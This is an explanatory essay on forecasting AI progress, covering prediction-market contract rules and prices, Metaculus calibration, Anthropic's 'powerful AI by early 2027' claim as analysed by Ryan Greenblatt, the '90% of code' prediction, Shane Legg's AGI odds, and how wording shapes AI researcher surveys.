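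Huang's remarks could still affect the market's price. A machine-written summary on Polymarket's page attributes a brief spike in the odds to his rhetoric, which might explain the 33-cent high. Buyers may have thought OpenAI would follow his lead, or may not have read the rule.

The titles of these markets can mislead. Kalshi, Polymarket's main competitor, calls its version "When will OpenAI achieve AGI?", but the rule again requires OpenAI to announce it, according to Solflare's *When will OpenAI achieve AGI?*, a copy of the listing from April 2026. Kalshi traders gave a 15% chance to an announcement before 2027, 26% before 2028 and 44% before 2030. A reader who saw only the title could easily mistake 44% for the chance that AGI will exist before 2030.

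Even an announcement might leave room for argument, for example if an OpenAI executive said in an interview that the company had "basically" built AGI. ClearMarket's *Will OpenAI announce it has achieved AGI before 2027?* points out that the contract draws on several sources and has no rule for what happens if they disagree. On Polymarket, holders of a digital token called UMA vote on disputed contracts. Mint's *The mysterious crypto judges who settle polymarket disputes*, a Wall Street Journal report, examined a year of these votes. In nearly one dispute in five, at least one voter had money on the outcome, and in most disputes the ten largest holders had more than half the votes. A spokesman for the foundation behind UMA said it had seen no credible evidence of manipulation, and Polymarket said only 0.2% of its contracts go to a vote. But the OpenAI contract is vaguer than most, so its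 price partly reflects guesses about how UMA holders would vote.

One such dispute also concerned the gap between an event and its announcement. The company Strategy sold some Bitcoin between 26 and 31 May 2026 and disclosed the sale on 1 June. Bitcoinist's *Polymarket Users Cry Foul After $85 Million Bet On MicroStrategy's Bitcoin Sale* (2026) reports that the proposed answer to whether it had sold any by 31 May was "no", because confirmation came a day late. Shares in "no" were already trading at 99.8 cents before the token holders had voted.

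### A release market from start to finish

Contracts on release dates are clearer, since people can check whether they have access to a model. On 1 August 2026 OpenAI described a system called Astra as its "next major model". Polymarket's *OpenAI's Astra released by* (2026) opened that evening, with a separate contract for each of five deadlines. As with GPT-6, only access for the general public counted as a release.

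The main news came on 7 August, when OpenAI said it could not rule out that Astra had "critical" cyber capabilities and slowed the release for more testing. According to the page for a related Polymarket contract, *GPT-6 released by*, the price for 31 August "plunges" on reports of the pause. The end of September was far enough away to allow for a delay. In July traders had given GPT-6 about a 78% chance of coming out by 30 September, and in mid-August they gave Astra the same chance, though the match is only approximate because the two contracts had different rules. *OpenAI新AI模型數週內問世* (2026), a Taiwanese report from 商傳媒, gives the July figure and two further prices from about 19 August.

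| Release by | Price, about 14 August | Price, about 19 August | Outcome on OpenAI's stated schedule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 August | 1% | | no |
| 31 August | 13% | | no |
| 15 September | 40% | 59% | yes |
| 30 September | 78% | 72% | yes |
| 31 October | 89% | | yes |

Subtracting each price from the next gives the probability of a release in each period. In mid-August traders put 27% on the first half of September, 38% on the second half and 22% on October or later. Five days later they thought a release by 15 September was much more likely, but they had also raised the chance of a wait beyond September from 22% to 28%. News could have caused both changes, for example by suggesting that OpenAI would either finish its tests soon or find a serious problem. Thin trading could also explain them, since traders had put only $13,473 into the contract for 15 September by mid-August.

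OpenAI began the rollout on 3 September. A "limited set of organizations" got the model that day, and all paying ChatGPT users would get it "over the coming days", according to the announcement quoted in *GPT-6 Astra* (Willison, 2026). The first day's access was too narrow to count under Polymarket's rule. Access for ChatGPT subscribers would presumably count, and OpenAI scheduled that for before 15 September. In that case, the mid-August price for that date would have a Brier score of 0.36, worse than the 0.25 for a 50% forecast, and the price five days later would score 0.17.

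Miller (2026) reports in *Market Odds Surge for GPT-5.5 Release Amid Speculation and Leaks* that the price of a yes on the release of GPT-5.5 by 23 April 2026 rose from 64% to 93% in a week, after a leak from OpenAI's coding tool Codex. The odds rose from 1.8:1 to about 13:1, so traders behaved as if the week's news had a likelihood ratio of about 7.5. The imaginary forecaster who saw GPT-6 in the documentation used a ratio of only 2, but her deadline was three months away, and a leak is stronger evidence when the deadline is only days away.

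### The "best" model, according to a leaderboard

Traders put far more money into contracts on which company will have the best AI model at the end of a month. They traded $22.3 million on Polymarket's June 2026 question, nearly 300 times the total for the AGI contract. On 27 April they gave Anthropic a 43% chance of winning and Google 33%. Anthropic's chance had risen to 85% by 11 June, and it won.

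Polymarket and Kalshi both settle these contracts using Arena, a public leaderboard. Lance!'s *Mercado de previsão sobre quem vai dominar a IA em 2026* (2026) explains that Arena's users see two answers without knowing which models wrote them and vote for the one they prefer. A statistical model, similar to the Elo ratings in chess, turns the votes into scores. "Best" therefore means that people preferred a model's answers in text conversations, so a model that is far better at programming could still lose.

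Polymarket and Kalshi both run markets on the Arena leaderboard, but Polymarket's traders bet on a company and Kalshi's bet on a named model, as DeFi Rate's *Google leads the race for November's best AI model* (2026) describes. In July 2026 Anthropic won on Polymarket, but every model that Kalshi had listed lost, so someone who was right about Anthropic and bought all the Claude models on Kalshi would have lost her whole stake. For December, one site checks Arena at 10 a.m. New York time and the other at noon, so a change at the top between the checks could give them different winners.

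A contract that pays only for first place also makes small leads look large. On 24 November, Polymarket put Google's chance of winning that month at 97.25%. Its three leading models, Carbon, Argon and Neon, scored 1,539, 1,528 and 1,523. If Arena's scores follow the usual Elo scale, an 11-point lead means that users prefer Carbon's answer to Argon's about 52% of the time. On Kalshi, that lead would be enough for a share in Carbon to pay $1 and a share in Argon to pay nothing.

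Prices for later months can change quickly. On 14 August, Kalshi's traders gave Claude a 66% chance of being the top AI at the end of 2026, ChatGPT 14.5%, and xAI's Grok 9.4%. That left about 10% for everyone else, including Google, which took first place in October.

### Employees who already know

Many people inside OpenAI know the planned launch dates that outside forecasters have to guess. The Information reports that companies are "scrambling" to prevent employees from using confidential information to bet on such markets. Bets on the latest OpenAI model reached nearly $10 million in one week. Any ban is hard to enforce because Polymarket's traders can appear under nicknames or strings of characters, as they do in Struct's list. Bitcoinist mentions two federal arrests for insider trading connected with Polymarket by June 2026, but doesn't link either to AI.

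Suppose an OpenAI employee had known in mid-August that Astra would be public by 15 September. She could have bought yes shares at 40 cents and made 60 cents on each. Her buying would have pushed the price up. (The price did rise to 59 cents, but that isn't evidence that anyone cheated, since outsiders were also following the news.) A business that used the price to plan its own launch would have had a better forecast because of her trades, without betting anything.

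The people who sold her those shares would have paid for that improvement. They had studied the public evidence and might have judged it well, but she already knew the answer. She would also have broken her employer's confidence for private gain. Economists' usual defence of insider trading is that it gets information into prices sooner. This is correct, but it doesn't address who should bear the cost.

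The gain in accuracy may not last, either. If outsiders expect to lose to employees, they will demand a wider gap between the buying and selling prices, or stop trading. The price will then be accurate only when an insider happens to bet. Some employees can also influence the outcome. A manager with a large bet on a September release has a reason to hurry the safety tests. An "official representative" of OpenAI could in principle settle the AGI contract with one sentence, though only about $9,000 was available to trade against in June, so the profit would have been small.

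### Metaculus, where forecasters bet no money

Metaculus users submit probabilities and are scored on them, rather than buying shares. Because no money is tied up until a question is settled, it is practical to ask about events decades away. The main forecast is a median, so no single user can shift it much, whether they are rich, stubborn or far better informed than the others. On Polymarket, a better-informed user could move the price by betting more money.

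One of its best-known questions asks when the first "weakly general AI" will be publicly announced. A single system has to meet four requirements:

- It passes a Turing test of the kind used for the Loebner Silver Prize, in which judges exchange text with a program and a person and try to tell which is which.
- It scores at least 90% on a demanding version of the Winograd Schema Challenge, a test of working out what a pronoun refers to.
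- It reaches the 75th percentile on the mathematics section of the SAT, the American college entrance exam, from images of the pages and with fewer than ten SAT exams in its training data.
- It learns the old video game *Montezuma's Revenge* well enough to explore all 24 rooms in under 100 hours of play.

The system must also be able to explain what it is doing, so a company can't just bundle four programs together.

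Between August 2025 and July 2026 the median date for this question moved later, even though AI systems' benchmark scores rose. Part of the reason may be that a forecaster's median moves later as time passes without the event happening. For example, a forecaster in August 2025 might give the event a 20% chance in the next twelve months, 30% in the year after that and 20% in the third year, which puts her median at the end of July 2027. If the event doesn't happen in the first year, her new median is the date that splits the remaining 80% in half, which is about the end of January 2028, six months later than before, even if she has heard no bad news about AI.

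The wording probably matters too. All four requirements have to hold at once, so the date depends on whichever is met last. Better scores in mathematics don't help if nobody has trained the same model on a 1980s video game, and companies have little commercial reason to do so. The limit on SAT exams is hard to meet for any model trained on much of the internet. Forecasters who notice these obstacles can reasonably move their dates later even if they think AI is more capable than they had expected. The median alone doesn't show how much each explanation contributes.

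The best available evidence on Metaculus's accuracy comes from its own staff, who reviewed 64 resolved yes-or-no questions about AI and found that the community's forecasts had an average Brier score of 0.207. A critic had used a smaller set of questions, with a score of 0.237, to argue that the site did little better than chance. The staff replied that even a perfectly calibrated forecaster gets poor scores on hard questions. For example, someone who was right to say 29% or 71% every time would score about 0.206. When the staff simulated outcomes assuming the community's probabilities were exactly right, the score was still worse than 0.207 nearly a quarter of the time. The 64 questions are therefore too few to prove whether the community is well or badly calibrated.

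Metaculus also publishes a second forecast, which gives more weight to users with good records and pushes the result away from 50%. It did better than the plain community forecast on the yes-or-no questions, with a Brier score of 0.182. On 88 questions about dates and quantities, it scored 0.103, slightly worse than the community forecast's 0.096. These are Brier scores averaged over every possible threshold, such as "by 2027" and "by 2028". Both forecasts beat the 0.172 that someone would get by treating every value in the permitted range as equally likely. A Metaculus staff member explained that the community had been overconfident on its worst questions about quantities, and that making those forecasts more extreme made them worse.

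Those questions ranged from research funding to export bans, and the staff warn that a good overall record doesn't guarantee an accurate forecast on any particular question. Forecasts of when AGI will arrive are especially doubtful, because no earlier question about it has resolved yes.

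## Anthropic's expectation of "powerful AI" by early 2027

Unlike traders and Metaculus users, AI companies rarely put a number on their forecasts, even for their own technology. On 6 March 2025 Anthropic (2025), which makes the Claude models, answered a White House request for advice on AI policy. It asked the government to prepare for "powerful AI", which it anticipated "could emerge as soon as late 2026 or 2027". Anthropic made a stronger claim in a summary on its website: "we expect powerful AI systems will emerge in late 2026 or early 2027".

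Both documents define powerful AI by the same four properties:

- It matches or exceeds Nobel Prize winners intellectually across most disciplines.
- It can use every interface that a person doing digital work can use, including text, audio, video, mouse, keyboard and the internet.
- It can work through complex tasks on its own for hours, days or even weeks, and asks for clarification when it needs to, as a good employee would.
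- It can control laboratory equipment, robots and manufacturing tools through digital connections.

The company's shorthand for all this is "a country of geniuses in a datacenter".

The summary credits the forecast to *Machines of Loving Grace*, an October 2024 essay by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. But Amodei wrote only that powerful AI "could come as early as 2026" and that it might also take much longer. The submission to the White House also contains a much firmer claim, that "Powerful AI technology will be built during this Administration", which ends in January 2029. When Semafor covered the proposals, it reported that Amodei expected such systems to "reach consumers as early as next year". Anthropic had instead forecast when the systems would emerge, and a company could easily build one and not release it for a while.

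### How likely is "expect"?

In Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*, written in late 2025, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt tried to work out what probability Anthropic meant. "We expect" sounds like more than 50%, but "could" and Amodei's remark elsewhere that the company was "pretty well on track" sound more like a substantial chance, perhaps anything above 25%. Greenblatt assumed about 50% for the sake of argument.

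He reads the sentence about the administration as perhaps 80% by January 2029. The probability this implies for July 2027 depends on how the chance is spread over time. It would be 62% if the monthly chance had been constant from March 2025, and 41% if it had been zero before October 2026 and constant afterwards.

Intelligence agencies ran into this problem long before AI companies did. In March 1951 American analysts wrote that an attack on Yugoslavia that year "should be considered a serious possibility". Sherman Kent, who had helped produce the estimate, told a State Department official that he had meant odds of about 65 to 35 in favour. The official was startled because he had assumed much lower odds. Kent then asked the colleagues who had agreed on the wording what odds they had meant, and their answers ranged from 20–80 to 80–20.

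Kent proposed giving a few phrases fixed numerical meanings in *Words of Estimative Probability* (1964). The US intelligence community's current official scale, set out in Intelligence Community Directive 203 (ICD 203), differs slightly from his.

| Term in ICD 203 | Range | Nearest term on Kent's scale | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Almost certain | 95–99% | Almost certain | 87–99% |
| Very likely | 80–95% | | |
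| Likely | 55–80% | Probable | 63–87% |
| Roughly even chance | 45–55% | Chances about even | 40–60% |
| Unlikely | 20–45% | Probably not | 20–40% |
| Very unlikely | 5–20% | | |
| Almost no chance | 1–5% | Almost certainly not | 2–12% |

Greenblatt thinks Anthropic's forecast is "very unlikely" to come true and gives it a probability of around 6%. That fits the ICD 203 definition of "very unlikely", but on Kent's scale 6% is "almost certainly not". Neither scale defines "expect", the word Anthropic used.

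A scale also does little for readers who don't have it in front of them. In *Verbal probabilities*, Wintle and colleagues (2019) gave 924 people statements containing the ICD 203 terms and asked what probabilities the statements conveyed. One group saw the official range in brackets after each term, as in "very unlikely (05–20%)". Another could click to open the full table, a third could see the range by hovering over the term, and a fourth got no help. On average, people's interpretations matched the standard 32% of the time without help and 66% of the time with the range in brackets. Only the brackets made a substantial difference, presumably because few people look up a word they think they already understand.

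*The interpretation of IPCC probabilistic statements around the world* (Budescu and colleagues, 2014) tested sentences from the UN climate panel's reports on 25 samples of people in 24 countries, using 17 languages. Readers consistently took the statements to mean probabilities closer to 50% than the panel intended, giving figures that were too low for "very likely" and too high for "very unlikely". Adding numbers to the words again reduced the error. Anthropic could have avoided most of the argument about its forecast by adding "(about 50%)" after "we expect".

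### Making the forecast testable

"Smarter than a Nobel Prize winner" isn't something anyone can check on a given date. Greenblatt therefore asked what a system that fitted the description would be able to do. He used Amodei's essay as well as the submission, because the essay adds that a company could run millions of copies at 10 to 100 times human speed. From this he inferred that powerful AI could automate three kinds of work:

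- all or virtually all of AI research and development, so that progress continued without human help at least about as fast as it would have with human labour;
- virtually all the research work that people can do remotely, at any one company or laboratory in most scientific fields;
- the vast majority of white-collar jobs that people can do remotely, with enough computing power to take over perhaps a quarter of such work in America at once.

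He would call the forecast clearly false if AI systems obviously couldn't do any of this by the start of July 2027. He reads "early 2027" as the first four months of the year, so the July date gives Anthropic some extra time. He treats AI research as the minimum requirement and the easiest to check, at least for people who work at an AI company. The other two could take longer to judge, because an AI needs time to absorb the background knowledge for each job and a company might not release its best system quickly.

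This is a demanding reading, and Greenblatt admits he had to guess at parts of it. Amodei might have meant a machine that could do the work of any one brilliant person but not replace a whole company of people who think differently. Greenblatt rejects this weaker reading because it fits poorly with the phrase "country of geniuses". Someone who accepted it should give the prediction a probability higher than 6%.

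Whether Anthropic meant 50% or 25% also affects how strongly the result will favour one forecast over the other. Greenblatt gives a 94% chance that powerful AI won't arrive by July 2027. If it doesn't, the result will favour his forecast by 1.9 to 1 over a 50% forecast from Anthropic, and by 1.25 to 1 over a 25% forecast. If it does, the result will favour Anthropic's forecast by 8.3 to 1 or 4.2 to 1, respectively. Greenblatt accepts that one failed 50% forecast isn't grounds for a big update, but he wants the people who made it to admit that it failed.

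### What would have to happen first

Earlier milestones are a better test of Anthropic's forecast than waiting until July 2027. Anthropic had published almost none, so Greenblatt derived his own by working backwards from an assumed arrival in March 2027. He started from *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario by other forecasters in which something like powerful AI appears in September 2027. In October 2025, he thought real AI was about where the scenario had placed it in June 2025. The scenario takes 27 months to get from that point to September 2027, but an arrival in March 2027 left only 17, so he compressed the scenario's remaining timeline to about 60% of its length.

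| Date | What AI would have to do inside an AI company | Speedup of research engineers |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | (starting point) | 1.3 times |
| March 2026 | Usually complete tasks that take an engineer a day | 1.8 times |
| June 2026 | Usually complete tasks that take two weeks | Almost 3 times |
| September 2026 | Usually complete tasks that take many months | About 5 times |
| December 2026 | Do virtually all research engineering | |
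| February 2027 | Do virtually all AI research and development | |
| March 2027 | Meet the definition of powerful AI | |

The speedup column measures how much faster engineers would have to work without AI to be as useful as they are with it. Greenblatt himself expected progress to be three or four times slower than the table shows. He thought AI in December 2026 would be roughly where the table puts it in March 2026, with engineers 1.75 times as fast.

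His main reason was a trend that the research organisation METR had found in AI systems' time horizons. A time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled human, that a system completes at a given success rate. If the trend continued, AI systems would complete 16-hour tasks at a 50% success rate, or 3-hour tasks at 80%, by the end of 2026. He guessed that horizons on real work inside an AI company were about half as long as on METR's tests, which would reduce the 16 hours to 8. The table required AI to do nearly everything a research engineer does by then.

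Greenblatt thinks AI will speed up its own development enough to beat the trend, but not by early 2027. Experiments also need computing power and ideas, so he estimates that making engineers ten times faster might make AI progress only about 70% faster. He also does not want to rely on a sudden breakthrough, since ones big enough to break the trend seem to happen about once a decade.

Greenblatt had more sympathy for people who distrusted the trend altogether. Eighteen months earlier, AI systems could barely do software engineering on their own, and now they were decent at it. They looked likely to beat every benchmark anyone could name within a year or two. Someone watching this might reasonably expect AI to fully automate software engineering in another 18 months. Partly for this reason, Greenblatt gave a 15% chance that engineers would become more than ten times faster by the end of 2026.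 But even if AI had fully taken over engineering by then, he thought powerful AI by early 2027 was less likely than not, because closing the remaining gap could take one to four years. If powerful AI required the tenfold speedup first, these two judgements would put its probability by early 2027 below about 7.5%, which is consistent with his 6% forecast.

Greenblatt also described what would change his forecast. If AI was on the faster schedule in June 2026, with engineers working three times as fast and AI usually completing tasks of several weeks, he would raise his probability of powerful AI by early 2027 from 6% to perhaps 15%, a likelihood ratio of about 2.8. If 2026 went as he expected, he would move his timelines slightly later.

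Greenblatt argues that he can reasonably expect to lower his forecast, because an upward revision would be less likely but larger. Suppose he gave the June milestones a 15% chance. Reaching them would raise his forecast nine points, from 6% to 15%, and missing them would lower it by less than two points, to about 4.4%. The average, weighted by those chances, is still 6%, even though he would usually revise downwards.

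### Who writes 90% of the code?

In a March 2025 interview, Amodei had made one forecast with a much earlier deadline. He said of AI writing 90% of the code, "I think we'll be there in three to six months", which meant between June and September 2025. He added that in twelve months "we may be in a world where AI is writing essentially all ...". This second forecast is much harder to get wrong because "may" is compatible with almost any probability, though people often quote it as a promise.

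He didn't say whose code he meant. The Information took him to mean all code everywhere and, more than six months later, asked Claude to grade the prediction. Claude gave it an F, citing industry surveys and estimating that AI wrote about 40% of all code and 20 to 25% of the code that reached production. (A chatbot's summary of surveys is not strong evidence, but the shortfall is too large for that to matter much.)

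Amodei defended the forecast by pointing to his own company. In September 2025 he said Claude wrote "70, 80, 90%" of Anthropic's code. The top of that range would meet the forecast, but the bottom would not. In October he told Marc Benioff, the head of the software company Salesforce, that the 90% figure was "absolutely true" within Anthropic and some companies it worked with. When Benioff asked whether he meant all of Anthropic's code, Amodei said it was true "on many teams" but not uniformly.

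In Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?*, Greenblatt checked this claim, partly by talking to Anthropic employees. He concluded that it was false on the usual measure, the share of lines that engineers merge into the company's shared code. A minority of teams were at around 90%, but the average was closer to 50%. The share might be close to 90% if it included all useful code, even scripts that are run once and deleted.

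In January 2026 Boris Cherny, the head of Anthropic's coding tool Claude Code, said that AI had written 100% of his code for more than two months, according to Nolan (2026) in *Top engineers at Anthropic, OpenAI say AI now writes 100% of their code*. Cherny is not a typical programmer, but Anthropic gave a company-wide figure in June, stating in *When AI builds itself* that Claude had written over 80% of the code the company merged in May.

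| Whose code | When | Share written by AI | Did it reach 90%? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone's | Late 2025 | About 40% | No |
| Everyone's, in production | Late 2025 | 20–25% | No |
| Anthropic's, merged | October 2025 | About 50% | No |
| Anthropic's, including one-off scripts | October 2025 | Closer to 90% than 50% | Perhaps |
| Some Anthropic teams' | October 2025 | About 90% | Yes |
| Cherny's own | January 2026 | 100% | Yes |
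| Anthropic's, merged | May 2026 | Over 80% | Not clearly |

The forecast failed on the natural readings of "the code". It holds only for a choice of teams or a way of counting that Amodei didn't mention when he made it. But it was much closer for Anthropic than for the world. Greenblatt guessed in late 2025 that the company would reach 90% 9 to 15 months after the original prediction. May 2026 was the fourteenth month, so "over 80%" suggests that his guess was about right or slightly optimistic.

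Greenblatt also tried to score the forecast. If Amodei's median was four and a half months, he was implicitly giving about a 65% chance of success within six months and a 35% chance of failure. Greenblatt thinks he would have won a little over one bit from Amodei, which means he would have put the chance of failure at a bit more than twice Amodei's, or over 70%. However, Greenblatt never published a number at the time, so this is his own reconstruction, made after the forecast had failed.

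Simpler scoring leaves out most of this detail. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026), a site that uses language models to check its verdicts, marks the 90% claim as "Missed". It marks the Olympiad gold medal as a "Hit" for Yudkowsky, although he had only put the probability at "at least 16%".

Even if AI had written 90% of code, engineers' work would have sped up by far less than a factor of ten. If an engineer spends 30% of her time writing code and AI removes nine-tenths of that, she works about 1.4 times as fast. Anthropic's own staff reported in autumn 2025 that Claude made them 20 to 40% faster. AI also makes it easy to produce code that nobody would have paid a person to write, which raises the percentage without adding much value.

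Over a longer period, forecasts by company leaders have held up fairly well. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared several groups' forecasts with 18 months of progress and found that the leaders were only slightly too optimistic, while superforecasters and most experts expected too little. His rule of thumb is that when the leaders promised something in six months, it took six to 18. If the same one- to threefold range applied to Anthropic's forecast for March 2027, made two years ahead, powerful AI would arrive between that date and early 2031. Nobody has tested the rule on forecasts made that far ahead.

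### Where the forecast stood in December 2026

By early December 2026, "late 2026" was nearly over and Greenblatt's deadline was seven months away. AI had just produced its most impressive scientific result so far. On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, published a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers, that he had produced with Claude. The proof has over 17 million lines in Lean, a language that lets a computer check each step. Inc. Russia reports that Andrew Sutherland of MIT had finished a series of independent technical checks by 27 November, and that the proof passed all the main ones. The Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers $1 million for a proof, had not yet accepted it.

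Amodei's essay gave proving unsolved theorems as an example of what powerful AI could do, so this is evidence for his side. But VentureBeat's *AI is collapsing centuries of math and science research into days* (2026) notes that people still set the agenda, supplied the initial strategies and had to make sense of the results. Greenblatt's test is whether AI can run AI research without such help, so this doesn't meet it. METR's November report about Anthropic's pace of progress is more direct evidence on that question than any theorem.

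Anthropic does not appear to have replaced its forecast with a new date. Jack Clark, one of its founders, confirmed in September 2025 that the company still held roughly that view. According to thezvi's *AI #197*, Amodei's newest essay sets out what AI legislation should include and what Anthropic has already done on its own.

Greenblatt has been more open about changing his mind, though his forecasts concern a slightly different event. In Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025), he roughly halved his probability that AI would fully automate AI research within three years, which had been about 25%. By April 2026 he had raised his estimate, and Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* puts his probability of full automation by the end of 2028 at just under 30%, up from about 15%. He also expected that by the end of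 2026 AI would have an even chance of completing software tasks that take people years or decades, provided the results were easy to check and the work needed few new ideas.

The move from 15% to just under 30% implies a likelihood ratio of about 2.3. If the same evidence applied equally to powerful AI by early 2027, it would raise that probability from 6% to about 13%. It probably applies less to the earlier date, since Greenblatt expects a long delay between automating well-defined software work and automating everything else. He calls his guesses unstable. In a later post (listed in 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*), he wrote that he would "radically shorten" his timelines if Anthropic's Mythos model had really made its staff four times as productive.

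### Shane Legg's number

Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, gives forecasts that are much easier to use. The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI"* reports that he gave a 50% chance of "minimal AGI" by 2028, meaning an artificial agent that can do the cognitive tasks most people can typically do. He expected "full AGI" three to six years later. It would cover the whole range of human thought, including new scientific theories and symphonies. In September 2026 he was still "comfortable" with 50%, according to CNA's *DeepMind co-founder warns AI capabilities must not outrun safety controls, FT reports*. Keeping the same probability with less time left implied that he had seen some encouraging evidence.

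In November, after the Riemann proof and several other results, he raised the figure from 50% to 65%, according to Inc. Russia. In the language of ICD 203, minimal AGI went from a "roughly even chance" to "likely". The update may have been larger than it looks, because his earlier forecast was for "by 2028", which can include the year 2028, and in the newer report he says "before 2028".

Legg's 65% and Greenblatt's 6% are compatible. Minimal AGI has to match ordinary people, while powerful AI has to match Nobel Prize winners and run a research programme, and Legg's deadline is six months later. Someone who accepted both forecasts would have to believe that AI will take a while to get from typical to exceptional human ability.

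Legg has also proposed a way to settle the question. A system would have to pass tests of all the typical human cognitive tasks, and then teams of people with full access to its inner workings would have to search for months without finding a weak point. This is stricter than any of the market rules about AGI. Because the search takes months, a system finished in November 2027 couldn't pass until 2028, so Legg would need to say whether his 65% refers to building the system or to passing the test.

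His colleague Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, gives years without probabilities. In December 2025 he thought AGI could be five to ten years away, in May 2026 he suggested about 2030, and by October he had moved up to 2028 or 2029, according to Tom's Guide's *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028*. Anyone scoring him has to guess how confident he was, as Greenblatt had to with Anthropic. Hassabis has also acknowledged choosing some of his urgent language to make governments and the public take AI more seriously. If 2027 ends without minimal AGI, Legg's 65% will get a Brier score of 0.42, compared with 0.25 if he had stayed at 50%.

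## Surveys of AI researchers and the wording of the question

Researchers who answer a survey usually have to give numbers, so nobody needs to guess what they meant by "expect". The longest-running survey of this kind comes from AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, which has questioned authors at leading AI conferences in 2016, 2022, 2023 and December 2024. It published the latest results only in September 2026, as AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. (The project's website calls this the largest survey of AI researchers at the time, although its own 2023 edition had 2,778 respondents.)

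AI researchers think there is a 50% chance that machines will be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2042, according to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian article on the survey results. The year was 2047 in the previous edition of the survey. But when AI Impacts asked about every occupation instead of every task, the 50% date was 2098.

### Asking for a year or for a probability

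AI Impacts uses two wordings to ask when an event will happen, and assigns each respondent one of them at random. Some get the probabilities 10%, 50% and 90%, and for each one say in how many years the event will be that likely to have happened. Others get a number of years, such as 40, and give the probability that the event will have happened by then.

A respondent who thinks an event has a 50% chance of happening within 40 years should answer "40 years" when asked how long it will take to reach a 50% chance, and "50%" when asked for the probability within 40 years. As a group, the 2016 respondents were not consistent in this way. Those asked how long it would take to reach a 50% chance of machines outperforming people at every task gave a median of 40 years, but those asked for the probability of this within 40 years gave a median of 30%.

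The size of this gap in years depends on how the yearly chance changes over time. If it stays constant, a 30% chance within 40 years implies a 50% chance within 78 years, so the 50% date is 2056 on one form of the question and 2094 on the other. If the yearly chance grows steadily from zero, the second date is about 2072, 16 years after the first.

Respondents were randomly assigned to one of the two forms, so the difference is unlikely to come from optimists getting one and pessimists the other. Most respondents probably hadn't worked out a probability for each year before they took the survey. People asked to name a year may start from a round number of decades, while people asked for the probability of something extraordinary may start from a low number, but this explanation is a guess. AI Impacts pools the two sets of answers, so its headline year lies between the years that each form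 would give alone.

### Every task and every occupation

The difference between tasks and occupations is larger. According to VentureBeat, the 2023 edition defined "high-level machine intelligence" as existing when unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, while "full automation of labor" required the same for every occupation. Both questions are about what machines could do, so slow adoption by employers shouldn't affect either answer.

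| Edition | Respondents | 50% date, every task | 50% date, every occupation | Gap in years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | 2138 | 77 |
| 2022 | 738 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 |
| December 2024 | 1,580 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 |

A job consists largely of tasks. A surgeon also has to combine her tasks and decide which comes next, but deciding what to do next is itself a task. If machines can do every task better than people, it is hard to see which job they couldn't do, and harder to see why the last jobs should take another 56 years.

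The question about tasks also tells respondents to assume that science continues without major negative disruption, and the one about occupations does not. Some of the gap could therefore reflect fear of wars, bans or disasters. For the 2023 survey, AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, a reanalysis by Tom Adamczewski, has the tasks forecast reaching 80% and the occupations forecast reaching 50% in the same year, 2110. (AI Impacts had originally published 2116 for the second.) For disruption to explain the whole gap, researchers would have to see a 37.5% chance of disruption bad enough to prevent full automation until after 2110, because 0.8 × 0.625 = 0.5. That seems too pessimistic to be the whole explanation, given that the median respondent that year put the chance of human extinction or something similar at only 5%.

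The order of the questions may also matter. Respondents answer questions about particular occupations before the question about full automation, and someone who has just thought about the hardest jobs will probably name a later date. AI Impacts does not claim to know which explanation is right. Adamczewski found that newspapers mostly report only the earlier date.

Older surveys used a much less demanding definition. In 2012 and 2013 the philosophers Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom surveyed four groups, including people at two conferences and the hundred most-cited authors in AI, and got 170 replies from 549 invitations. They defined high-level machine intelligence as a machine that could carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human. The median 50% date was 2040. The 50% date in AI Impacts' first survey, three years later, was 2061, but its definition required machines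 to outperform human workers at every task. The later date therefore doesn't necessarily mean that researchers had become more cautious.

The two definitions share a name, and even specialists confuse them. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* describes the 69-year gap in AI Impacts' 2023 results but gives Müller and Bostrom's definition for the earlier date. A reader of that review would conclude that researchers expected machines to match typical workers in most professions by 2047, although the survey respondents had forecast something much harder.

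Some researchers think AGI already exists, if it is defined loosely enough. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* describes an online poll of 103 researchers that the news site Cybernews ran in October 2026. The poll defined AGI as a system that can do a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person, including tasks outside its original training. About 22% said AGI already existed, and another 24% expected it within two years. The poll is too small to establish what the field thinks, and its results don't show that researchers have suddenly changed their minds since the 2042 forecast.

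### From individual answers to one year

AI Impacts starts by fitting a curve to each respondent's answers. Suppose a researcher gives the event a 10% chance by 2030, 50% by 2045 and 90% by 2090. The fitted curve is the gamma distribution with the smallest total squared gaps between its probabilities and hers. It starts at 0% today and climbs towards 100%. Only two numbers set its shape, so it usually misses some of her three answers slightly. For each future year, AI Impacts then averages the probabilities from all respondents' curves. The headline forecast is the year when that average reaches 50%.

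The average would be 50% in 2042 if every researcher gave a 50% chance by then. It would also be 50% if half of them gave 95% and the other half gave 5%. In the first case the whole field is unsure, while in the second nearly everyone is confident and about half of them will turn out badly wrong. The real answers are widely scattered. In the 2022 edition, almost every combination of a year and a probability had somebody who roughly endorsed it. The spread is just as wide on other questions, such as extinction or a similar loss of human power, where the middle half of the December 2024 answers ran from 1% to 25%, according to Hanania, in *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?*

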